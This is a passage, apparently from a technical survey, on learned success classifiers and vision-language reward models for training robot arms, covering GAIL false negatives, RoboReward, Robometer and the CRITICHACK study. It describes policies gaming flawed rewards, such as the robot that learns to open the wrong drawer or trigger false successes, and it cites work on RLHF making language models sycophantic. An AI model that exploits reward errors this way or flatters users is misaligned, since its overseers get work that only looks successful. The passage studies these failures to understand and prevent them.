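Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and robot recordings, with all the recordings labeled as negatives, and a share q of the recordings shows successes that look just like the examples. For an ordinary classifier, the most accurate score for a success is then 1/(1 + q). That is 1 when the robot always fails, 0.67 when it succeeds half the time and 0.5 when it always succeeds. Failures appear only among the negatives, so their score should be 0. A success therefore scores lower as the robot improves, but still higher than a failure.

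The larger loss comes from overfitting to irrelevant details of the success examples, such as the lighting in the photographs. If the agent is perfect, only such details distinguish its successes from the examples, so the network learns them and can score a success close to 0 instead of 0.5.

Singh and colleagues' robots still reached 100%, probably for several reasons. The stored experience included many early failures, which kept q well below 1, and training lasted only a few hours. Each "yes" from the person also added one of the robot's own successes to the positives, although the same image stayed among the negatives.

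*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* measures the effect in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), where a network called the discriminator compares the agent with an expert and provides the reward. The tests used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". The discriminator judged each whole episode together with its instruction.

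To isolate the effect of the false negatives, the paper used the game's true reward to remove successful episodes from the discriminator's negative examples. The agent never received that reward. The table gives success rates when expert demonstrations were scarce, between about 2,000 and 5,500 per task.

| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object at a given location | Put one object next to another |
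|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| GAIL with successes removed from the negatives | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| The paper's remedy | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Removing the mislabelled episodes nearly solved two of the tasks. On the task with two objects, the success rate rose to only 66.7%, so false negatives weren't the only obstacle there. With 64 times as many demonstrations, GAIL reached success rates of 94.9% to 98.7%. Simply copying the expert's actions did better, with at least 99.9% on every task.

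### Negatives that are real failures

Removing successes from the negative examples requires a true reward, which the learned reward is supposed to replace. The paper instead keeps the agent's episodes as negatives but pairs each with a random wrong instruction. If the agent was told to go to the yellow key and did so, the episode is almost certainly a failure for "go to the red ball". This is the reverse of Lin and colleagues' goal relabelling, which turned failures into correct examples of success.

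If a wrong instruction is too easy to spot, the discriminator can ignore what the agent does. For example, if the instruction mentions a red ball and the room has none, the first observation is enough to reveal the mismatch. A second discriminator therefore learns to tell finished demonstrations from ones cut off partway, always with the correct instruction. The agent's reward is the average of the two discriminators' rewards. Using wrong instructions alone gave success rates of about 90% on all three tasks, and adding the second discriminator raised them to the figures in the table.

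Two other variants show how repairing one error can bring back the other. One added a discriminator that compared the agent's episodes with the expert's and ignored the instruction. With scarce demonstrations, this reduced success on the two-object task from 91.4% to 59.4%, probably because the agent's successes were again among the negative examples. The other variant used only the expert's episodes, paired with right and wrong instructions. Even with all the demonstrations, it reached 53.1% on the two-object task, compared with 94.9% for ordinary GAIL. According to the paper, the agent exploited a discriminator that had never been trained on the agent's behaviour, which is the problem VICE was designed to fix.

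The remedy needs more than one possible instruction, so an agent that only had to go to a red ball was trained on the wider task of going to any object. Its success rate on the red ball task was 98.9%, compared with 78.5% for GAIL trained on that task alone.

### Attempts without labels

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, offer a solution that also works with a single goal. They treat the agent's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, and the expert's demonstrations as examples of success. Let η be the share of successes in the mixture. The average over all attempts is then η times the average over successes plus (1 − η) times the average over failures. The demonstrations can stand in for the successes, which gives

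(1 − η) × R(failures) = R(attempts) − η × R(demonstrations)

R is the average penalty a classifier would receive on a group of attempts if all of them were failures. If the penalty is 1 for each attempt the classifier accepts as a success, R is the share of attempts it accepts.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts with η = 0.3, so 30 succeed, and the classifier accepts 90% of the demonstrations and 35 of the attempts. If it also accepts 90% of the agent's successes, 27 of the 35 are real successes and the other 8 are false positives. GAIL would count all 35 as mistakes. The formula calculates the 8 false positives without any labelled failures, and training can then penalize only those.

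A large network can still drive this estimate down by memorizing the demonstrations. If it accepts all of them and none of the attempts, the right-hand side becomes 0 − 0.3, a negative number of false positives. Xu and Denil use an existing correction under which lowering the estimate past a small negative limit no longer counts as an improvement. Separating the agent's successes from the expert's then does little to reduce the training loss.

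The method depends on a good value for η, which is not known in advance and changes as the agent improves. If only 10 of the 100 attempts in the example had succeeded, about 9 of the 35 accepted attempts would be real successes and 26 would be false positives, but the formula would still give 8 false positives. If η is too low, the formula again counts real successes as mistakes. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the same formula to recorded robot data and sets η to 0.5 throughout. The calculation also assumes that the agent's successes resemble the expert's. If the agent finds a different way to succeed, the classifier may reject those successes without increasing the estimated error.

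Xu and Denil apply the same idea to the first problem, where a reward model is trained on a fixed set of labelled states. They train a second classifier to recognise states that resemble that set, using the labelled states as positives and the agent's experience as the unlabelled mixture. The agent receives the reward model's score where this classifier's output is above 0.5, and zero reward elsewhere. An arm over the coaster would then earn nothing if no labelled image looked like it. A new way of placing the mug would also earn nothing if it looked unlike the labelled images, so this protection against false positives can create false negatives.

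Xu and Denil tested the method on a standard benchmark task and two robot manipulation tasks with camera input. They report that it learned robust rewards from limited labels and did much better than a strong version of GAIL.

### Raising the threshold

Some recent robot systems use a simpler defence, counting an attempt as a success only if the classifier is very confident. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trained a robot arm to insert parts such as computer memory modules and electrical busbars. The robot earned a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeded 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

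Each task had its own classifier, trained on about 1,500 success images and 3,000 failure images and then frozen. The same design failed on every real task in Singh and colleagues' experiments, yet PAKT's final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts. PAKT's failure images were better targeted because Johannsmeier and Narang deliberately included near misses, such as a part inserted halfway or a memory module touching the wrong slot. The policy also had less opportunity to reach strange states, since it started from 20 demonstrations with the part already in the gripper and a person took over whenever it went off course. Johannsmeier and Narang do not report the classifiers' error rates or compare thresholds, so it is unclear how much the 0.85 threshold contributed.

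*VLAW* trains a robot policy partly on imagined attempts generated by a video model. Its success classifier is a general-purpose VLM fine-tuned on the robot's real attempts. The paper compares the classifier's threshold of 0.8 with a direct yes-or-no answer on 40 hand-labelled attempts, 22 successes and 18 failures. The rates in the lower half of the table are calculated from the counts.

| | Direct yes or no | Threshold of 0.8 |
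|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 | 10 |
| Successes missed | 7 | 12 |
| Failures accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Failures rejected | 10 | 16 |
| False positive rate | 44% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 32% | 55% |
| Youden's index (J) | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Share of accepted attempts that failed | 35% | 17% |

The threshold removed six of the eight false positives, but it also rejected five successes that the direct answer had accepted. More than half of all successes now counted as failures. J rose, but the sample is too small for much confidence in the increase. If two more failures had passed the threshold, J would have fallen slightly.

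Missed successes do relatively little harm in *VLAW* because the policy learns only by imitating accepted attempts. A missed success is therefore a lost example, whereas under GRPO it could push the policy away from correct behaviour. At these error rates, the system needs 1.5 times as many attempts as with the direct answer to collect the same number of real successes. That is practical when a video model generates 500 attempts per task, but much less so on a physical robot, where *VLAW* collected 50 per task in each round. Lost examples still matter, since halving the number of imagined attempts noticeably reduced the policy's performance on the hardest task, drawing a circle.

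Over two rounds of training, the average success rate on five tasks rose from 46% to 87%. Imitating only the successful real attempts gave 75%. These results support using imagined attempts, but *VLAW* did not train a comparison policy without the threshold.

Even with a fixed threshold, the training data gets worse when successes are rarer, because a larger share of the accepted attempts are failures. Before training, *VLAW*'s policy drew a complete circle in 22% of attempts. If the imagined attempts succeeded at the same rate and the error rates in the table applied, failures would make up about 70% of the attempts accepted by the direct answer and about 46% of those accepted with the threshold.

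A threshold also doesn't help when the classifier is confidently wrong. If the classifier wrongly scores an image of an arm over a coaster at 0.99, the image passes at a threshold of 0.5 or 0.85, and a policy trained against a frozen classifier can keep returning to that state.

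## General-purpose reward models scoring real robots

Most of the success classifiers described so far cover a single task, so every new task needs new labelled images. A general-purpose reward model avoids this. It is a VLM that takes a video of an attempt and a written instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", and returns a score. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 VLMs in this role, including two they trained, and used some of the scores to train a real robot arm.

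### Three wrong scores

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a vision-language model that Google DeepMind trained on robot data, partly to estimate how far a task has progressed. Lee and colleagues used it to score attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion) and describe three of its mistakes.

| Task | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pull a drawer out | The gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed | 5 |
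| Pull a drawer out | The drawer opened | 2 |
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | The gripper was still holding the toy above the towel at the end | 5 |

They then prompted the model to describe each video in detail. The descriptions named the right objects but got the decisive moment wrong. For the closed drawer, the model described fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling back. For the opened drawer, the description ended with the gripper in front of the handle, "appearing ready to grasp" it. For the toy, the model described the gripper lowering the monkey onto the towel.

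Lee and colleagues suggest that when the model sees partial evidence of such an action, it assumes the action took its usual course. The first description has the robot dragging the whole box by its handle, which doesn't open the drawer, so it would not justify a 5 even if it were true. The descriptions are evidence of what the model could make out in the videos, but they came from a separate prompt, so they don't show how it arrived at the scores.

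### Failures made from successful videos

Reward models have few failures to learn from. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot recordings, consists of demonstrations that people record to teach robots tasks. Lee and colleagues therefore gave every demonstration they used the top score, 5. A reward model trained only on such videos could score them all correctly by always answering 5. Lee and colleagues don't trace Gemini's mistakes to its training data, so it is unclear how much the shortage of failures contributed to them.

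The researchers created the missing failure examples from the successful videos in two ways. The first keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove is only a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf, and a complete failure if it was to clean the pot. The BabyAI study picked its wrong instructions at random, but here the VLM GPT-5 mini describes the video and plans four instructions that the video fulfils to increasing degrees. A smaller language model writes them out, and GPT-5 mini rejects inconsistent sets. The instructions that the video nearly fulfils name the same object as the original, so the reward model has to check what happened to that object.

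The second way keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, for example while the drawer is still closed. GPT-5 mini checks these examples too. All scores follow a rubric that considers only the final state:

- 1: nothing relevant to the instruction has changed.
- 2: there is a small change toward the goal, but not enough.
- 3: there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
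- 4: the result is nearly right, with one minor requirement unmet.
- 5: every requirement is met.

Lee and colleagues added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score how far each attempt got. These recordings include natural failures. They then fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open VLM Qwen3-VL on 45,072 examples in total, producing RoboReward 4B and RoboReward 8B.

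The manufactured failures are limited because they all show a competent robot, either doing a different task well or stopping partway through the right one. A gripper that slips off a handle, as in Gemini's first mistake, would appear only in the RoboArena recordings.

### What the average error hides

The test set, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, with instructions that don't occur in the training data. A person confirmed every score. Lee and colleagues compared the models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score and the correct one.

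| Model | Error on all sources | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, not fine-tuned | 1.032 | 0.929 |

GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its accuracy, because it helped create the test failures and filtered out those that conflicted with its own assessments. On RoboArena, where people assigned the scores, it was further behind RoboReward 8B. Accuracy also varied widely between sources. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one and 1.366 on another.

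Mean absolute error treats over-rewarding and under-rewarding alike. Suppose a reward model scores 50 failures that deserve a 1 and 50 successes that deserve a 5. The table compares three sets of mistakes. Its error rates assume that only a score of 5 counts as a success.

| Mistakes | Mean absolute error | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 failures scored 5 | 0.4 | 20% | 0% | 0.8 |
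| 10 successes scored 1 | 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 40 successes scored 4 | 0.4 | 0% | 80% | 0.2 |

If the policy trains on the raw scores, successes earn an average of 3.2 points more than failures in all three cases. If only a 5 earns a reward, the third model gives most successes no reward. The average error also doesn't show whether the 10 rewarded failures share something a policy could learn to repeat.

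A serious mistake can look small on this measure. The robot that held the toy above the towel failed to put it there, but the rubric's instructions to the checking model allow a failure to release the gripper to count as a minor omission. The attempt might therefore deserve a 4, and Gemini's 5 would be off by only one point.

### Did the manufactured failures help?

Lee and colleagues also trained versions of the 4B model with some of the manufactured failures left out.

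| Training data for the 4B model | Error on all sources | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Without manufactured failures, the error rose to 1.450, worse than the 1.032 of the same VLM before fine-tuning. Training on demonstrations that all had the top score had apparently made the model's scores too high outside RoboArena.

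On RoboArena, the manufactured failures made almost no difference. The improvement was on data from the other sources, where the test failures were made by the same relabelling and cutting as the training failures. Lee and colleagues conclude that the added examples teach the model to recognise failures across many robots and scenes. But the results would look similar if the model had mainly learned to recognise manufactured failures. Training a robot with the weaker versions of the model could have helped to settle this, but Lee and colleagues report no such test.

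### Training a real arm

For the robot experiments, Lee and colleagues started with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a movement, trained on demonstrations. Their reinforcement learning method, DSRL, leaves this policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed it. The robot trained for 6,000 steps on each task, with at most 70 steps per attempt and a single reward at the end. Neither reward model had trained on these tasks. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

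| Source of rewards | Toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On the toy task, the two reward models led to very different results, with 10 successes against 2. A policy that earns a 5 for holding the toy above the towel gets no extra reward for letting go. This may explain Gemini's result, but Lee and colleagues don't describe what the policy trained with Gemini did.

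The gap between RoboReward and the human is less certain. It amounts to five trials on one task and two on the other, so chance could account for much of it. The human also gave rewards of 0 or 1 while the models gave 1 to 5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RoboReward's mistakes.

### Progress scores and yes-or-no scores

Lee and colleagues had chosen the five-point scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks, with three random seeds. They trained VLMs to predict whether an attempt succeeded, its progress as a number between 0 and 1, or its progress in five levels, and then trained policies on the predictions. Policies trained on either kind of progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's own reward, while policies trained on predicted success or failure did much worse.

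The simulator's reward was a yes-or-no score, so such scores work well when they are correct, but they are hard to learn. One likely reason is that every mistake in a yes-or-no score changes the reward by its full range, whereas a mistake of one level on a five-point scale changes it by a quarter of that. Progress scores can also show which of a policy's failed attempts came closer to success, but they reward incomplete attempts even when every score is correct.

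In the same simulator, Lee and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. They saved the reward model at several stages during training, measured each version's error on unseen episodes, and used each version to train policies. Accuracy and policy performance had a correlation of 0.83.

This correlation is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about models that make different kinds of mistakes, because all the versions came from one VLM and were tested in the simulator they had trained in. Huang and colleagues' Crafter agents did badly even though their reward models were accurate on expert play.

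### A false success that ends the attempt

In Lee and colleagues' robot training, the reward model scored each attempt once, after it ended. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used the reward model both to score attempts and to end them. They compared RoboReward 4B with their own reward model, Robometer, on an arm that had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table. Attempts ended after 240 steps, or earlier if RoboReward gave a 5 or Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeded 0.6.

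The starting policy succeeded in 20% of attempts. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, success reached 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward, over 20 trials each. RoboReward often gave a 5 when the robot picked up something other than the bowl, which is one of the mistakes that the relabelled instructions should have taught it to catch. Of the 51 successes RoboReward reported during training, 45 were false. All 18 successes reported by Robometer were real, although it also has blind spots that training can amplify.

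A false success is especially attractive when it ends the attempt. At each step, the robot received −1 plus the model's progress estimate, which lies between 0 and 1. At a detected success, it received the estimate alone. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 until the model detects a success and then rises to 1. Ignoring the discount, the totals are:

- bowl on the table at step 100: 99 × (−0.5) + 1 = −48.5
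- wrong object picked up at step 40 and scored 5: 39 × (−0.5) + 1 = −18.5
- no success detected in 240 steps: 240 × (−0.5) = −120

The false success earns more than the real one because it comes sooner and stops the penalties. It also ends the attempt before the robot can go on to the bowl, which leaves fewer real successes to learn from. Even so, the policy trained with RoboReward improved from 4 successes in 20 trials to 11, so the errors seem to have slowed learning but not reversed it.

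The consequences were worse in a two-stage task, where the robot had to put a toy corn cob into a pot and then put on the lid. A detected success in the first stage moved the robot on to the second, where the penalty for each step was one point smaller. The starting policy tended to drop the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often scored this as a 5. The policy trained with RoboReward stayed at 20% success, and during evaluation it often dropped the corn into the dish rack. The policy trained with Robometer reached 70%.

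This comparison put RoboReward at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues built it to score complete attempts, and checking an unfinished attempt repeatedly gives a reward model many chances to be wrong. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false 5, 30 checks would produce at least one false 5 in 45% of attempts. Liang and colleagues also used the 4B version, which had a larger error than the 8B version on Lee and colleagues' benchmark. They chose it because it ranked attempts slightly better in their own tests.

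### Learning from comparisons

Many reward models learn progress from successful videos by assuming that it rises steadily. If a video has T frames, frame t gets the label t/T. Failed attempts can't be labeled this way, because the robot may approach the goal, drop the object and start again. It is much easier to tell which of two attempts was better, and Robometer uses these comparisons to learn from failures.

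During training, Robometer receives an instruction and two videos and estimates which video fulfils the instruction better. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the better one. That is about 0.1 when p is 0.9, and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Liang and colleagues build the pairs in three ways:

- They pair a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts that reached different degrees of completion.
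- They pair videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction.
- They pair part of a successful video with a version that runs partly or wholly backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its progress.

Robometer also learns to estimate progress and success for each frame, and it needs only one video when in use. It is based on the same VLM as RoboReward 4B. Its dataset of more than a million recordings covers 21 types of robot and includes many failed attempts.

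Liang and colleagues measured what the comparisons and the failures contributed on recordings from scenes outside the training data. In the table, "tracking" is the correlation between the progress score and time in successful videos. "Ranking" is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of attempts that the model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. "Gap" is how much higher the final score is for successes than for failures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

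| Training | Tracking | Ranking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The model trained only on progress tracked successful attempts almost perfectly, but it scored failures just 0.08 lower than successes. Testing it only on successful videos would not have revealed this problem. Adding comparisons to the training tripled the gap between success and failure scores, even without real failures. The reversed videos were particularly useful, since leaving them out of the full method cut the gap from 0.32 to 0.15.

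Part of Robometer's advantage over RoboReward comes from its data. Robometer scored 0.55 on ranking when Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's dataset alone, compared with 0.64 for the full version and 0.50 for RoboReward 4B.

An earlier reward model, VLAC, also learned from mismatched instructions and reversed pairs of images, but all its training videos showed successes. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues report in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that VLAC raised a robot's success rate on four tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. But in Liang and colleagues' tests, VLAC's ranking score was only 0.08. A reward model can therefore be useful on some tasks and still rank attempts poorly on unfamiliar robots.

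### Later tests

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested VLMs on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, in which most of the failures were natural. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models systematically leaned toward predicting success, as Gemini did with the toy above the towel.

Liang and colleagues found a similar bias in GPT-5 mini, even though it had the second-lowest average error on RoboRewardBench. On 70 failed and 30 successful attempts, it recognised every success but missed most of the failures, giving it a very high false positive rate. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Liang and colleagues used a different prompt from Lee and colleagues and inferred failure from changes in the progress scores.

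Fine-tuning on robot failures does not reliably help. In Navasardyan and colleagues' tests, models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the VLMs they were based on. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) compares a VLM before and after fine-tuning to judge success, and also tests Robometer and several commercial models. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's index.

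| Model | Familiar robot | J | Unfamiliar robots and labs | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 0.90 | 78.2% | 0.56 |
| The same VLM before fine-tuning | 88.1% | 0.76 | 79.4% | 0.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 0.87 | 77.8% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 0.84 | 73.9% | 0.48 |
| Robometer 4B | 67.7% | 0.35 | 59.8% | 0.20 |

"Familiar" and "unfamiliar" refer to RoboJev's training data. Fine-tuning helped on the robot it covered but not on the others, where every model was much less accurate. RoboJev and its base VLM received ten frames plus any available final views from other cameras, while the commercial models received four frames and Robometer received the whole video.

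Robometer's low figures are partly due to the threshold of 0.5 that Chen used for every model. On the unfamiliar robots, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 82% of the time, compared with 86% for Claude Opus 5.5. Robometer was better at ranking attempts than its yes-or-no answers suggest, and setting the threshold with some labelled attempts from the new robot might fix some of the errors. Chen hasn't yet trained a policy on RoboJev's scores, so RoboJev's effect on learning is unknown.

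Video doesn't always show whether a robot succeeded. Chen asked a person to judge 200 videos from public robot datasets, and the person could not tell for 65 of them. If a reward model always returns a confident score, its scores for those videos must be guesses. Robometer also can't sense contact forces, so it may miss an unstable grip until the object falls.

The wording of the instruction can also change the score. Chen calls this a known failure mode of these reward models, citing *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), but did not test RoboJev for it. If a robot trains with one fixed instruction whose wording makes the reward model too lenient, the result can be a systematic error that recurs in every attempt.

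## A robot that learns to open the wrong drawer while its success rate rises

RoboReward rewarded the robot for picking up the wrong object, and the problem was visible because it held back the robot's success rate. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CRITICHACK* that a policy can learn to act on the wrong object while its success rate rises, and that this happens with Robometer too. They also derive a rule for when it will happen and test the rule with predictions made before training.

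### Two tasks and three outcomes

In the drawer task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it is already partly open. In the stacking task, the arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, stands nearby and is either blue or a similar red.

Luo and colleagues use the simulator's record of every object to sort the attempts into three classes:

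- Success: the robot did what the instruction asked.
- Wrong-object failure: the requested task failed, and the robot either pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further open or stacked the decoy.
- Other failure: any other failed attempt. Most of these achieved little.

The reward models receive the instruction and eight camera frames of each attempt, but not this record. Robometer's reward is its estimated probability of success at the last frame. RoboReward 8B's reward is its score from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

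The robot's policy is a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations. Luo and colleagues use PPO to adjust all 252 million parameters of the network that produces the movements, whereas Lee and colleagues left their policy unchanged. Each training run has 40 rounds of 126 attempts, or 5,040 in total. As a control, Luo and colleagues train the same initial policy in the same way on a ground-truth reward from the simulator. For the drawer task, this reward is how far the middle drawer is open at the end, divided by 54 millimetres and capped at 1. If wrong-object failures rise only under the learned reward, that reward must be the cause, not the task or the algorithm.

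### Both rates go up

Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts at the drawer task and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training in percentage points, with 95% intervals, measured on the same 512 random seeds for every policy.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
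| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer, with progress rewards | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

All three learned rewards raised both the success rate and the rate of wrong-object failures. Under the ground-truth reward, the change in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error. An independent repetition with three more runs each for Robometer and the ground-truth reward gave similar results.

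The third row uses the reward from Liang and colleagues' robot experiments, which gives the robot a penalty at every step until Robometer detects a success. Robometer made no false detections in those experiments, but on a separate set of drawer attempts it accepted 89% of the wrong-object failures and only 73% of the successes. It also accepted the wrong-object failures earlier, at step 236 on average compared with step 295 for the successes, so the robot received fewer penalties when it opened the wrong drawer.

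Over all eight Robometer runs, the success rate rose by 10.0 points, but 5.1 of those points came from careless successes, in which the robot opened the upper drawer as well as the middle one. With the ground-truth reward, such successes accounted for 3.7 of the 14.5 points gained.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies, without further training, on a real robot arm facing a cabinet matched to the simulated one. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and the two rows for trained policies each combine three training runs.

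| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-object failures nearly tripled with Robometer. Their rate was 14.2 points higher than with the ground truth, with an interval from about 4 to 25 points, so Robometer clearly had more of these failures, though how many more is uncertain. The 6.7-point gain in success with Robometer could be due to chance, given the number of trials.

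### Why the reward model looked accurate

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and one that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

On the initial policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. But there were two kinds of failure among them, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, and the overall figure is an average weighted by their numbers:

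0.850 = (72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914

Robometer's scores barely separated successes from wrong-object failures, with an AUROC of 0.539, which is close to chance. They separated successes from all other failures very well, with an AUROC of 0.914. Only 17% of the failures involved the wrong object, so they had little effect on the overall AUROC. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

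To find out what Robometer was missing, Luo and colleagues gave it the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", its scores dropped to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged only 0.60. Robometer's scores reflected whether the robot was opening a drawer, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. RoboReward 8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin.

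Robometer's training on pairs of different tasks should have prevented this kind of error, but Liang and colleagues drew those pairs from their whole dataset, so many would have differed in the action or the scene as well as the object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding failures in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

### The growth rule

Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-object failures, 0.64 against 0.61. It may seem odd that training on these scores makes both more common. The explanation comes from a simplified model of training, in which the trained policy π is the one that maximizes

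average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the initial policy, and the second term is the KL penalty with its weight β. The best policy gives each possible attempt τ, with reward r(τ), the probability

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a prior belief, π₀, on the evidence of the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for whole attempts. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the quantity to be maximized turns it into

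β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy does better.

Adding up the probabilities of all attempts in one class gives the class's new share:

new share = old share × (average of exp(r/β) in the class) / (average of exp(r/β) over all attempts)

A large β means weak optimization. In that case exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

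new share ≈ old share × (1 + (mean reward of the class − overall mean reward)/β)

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs.

In the drawer task, the overall mean was only 0.32, because the other failures averaged about 0.18 and made up more than two thirds of the attempts. Wrong-object failures were far above the mean, so the rule predicts that both they and successes will become more common, while the other failures become less common.

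The table shows this calculation for a β of 0.3, assuming for simplicity that every attempt earns exactly the mean reward of its class.

| Outcome | Old share | Reward | exp(r/0.3) | Old share × exp(r/0.3) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 8.44 | 1.45 | 38.4% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 7.64 | 1.08 | 28.5% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.82 | 1.25 | 33.1% |

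Both outcomes roughly double. The actual shares after training were 27.4% and 25.0%, but the β of 0.3 is only an illustration, and real scores vary widely within each class.

Luo and colleagues did a fuller calculation with the individual scores of all 512 attempts, choosing β so that the average reward rose by as much as it had in training. The formula then gave increases of 9.7 points for success and 7.2 for wrong-object failures, compared with measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over the eight runs. For some other rewards, it gave the right direction but twice the measured gain in success. The formula only models changes in how often the policy does things it already did, whereas fine-tuning a whole network can also produce new behaviour.

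A second initial policy provided more direct evidence that successes and wrong-object failures both replace other kinds of failure. This "warm start" policy had already had some training on scores from RoboReward 8B and Robometer. Luo and colleagues trained it further with Robometer in five runs and compared its attempts before and after on the same seeds. Other kinds of failure turned into successes in 302 cases and into wrong-object failures in 189. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures turned into successes.

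### When success falls as well

As β gets smaller, the highest rewards count for more, and it starts to matter which of the two increasingly common outcomes, successes or wrong-object failures, scores higher. For the warm start, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean reward of 0.70 and successes 0.63. The next table applies the constant-reward simplification to both initial policies.

| β | First policy: success | First policy: wrong object | Warm start: success | Warm start: wrong object |
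|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 23.0% | 16.6% |
| 0.3 | 38.4% | 28.5% | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 0.1 | 60.7% | 36.9% | 40.5% | 58.8% |
| 0.02 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 4.0% | 96.0% |

At a β of 0.3, the two policies look similar. With stronger optimization, the first policy goes back to opening the right drawer, while the warm-started policy nearly stops opening it. With real scores, a class's mean score matters less under strong optimization than how many of the very highest scores belong to that class. In the warm-start experiments, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures.

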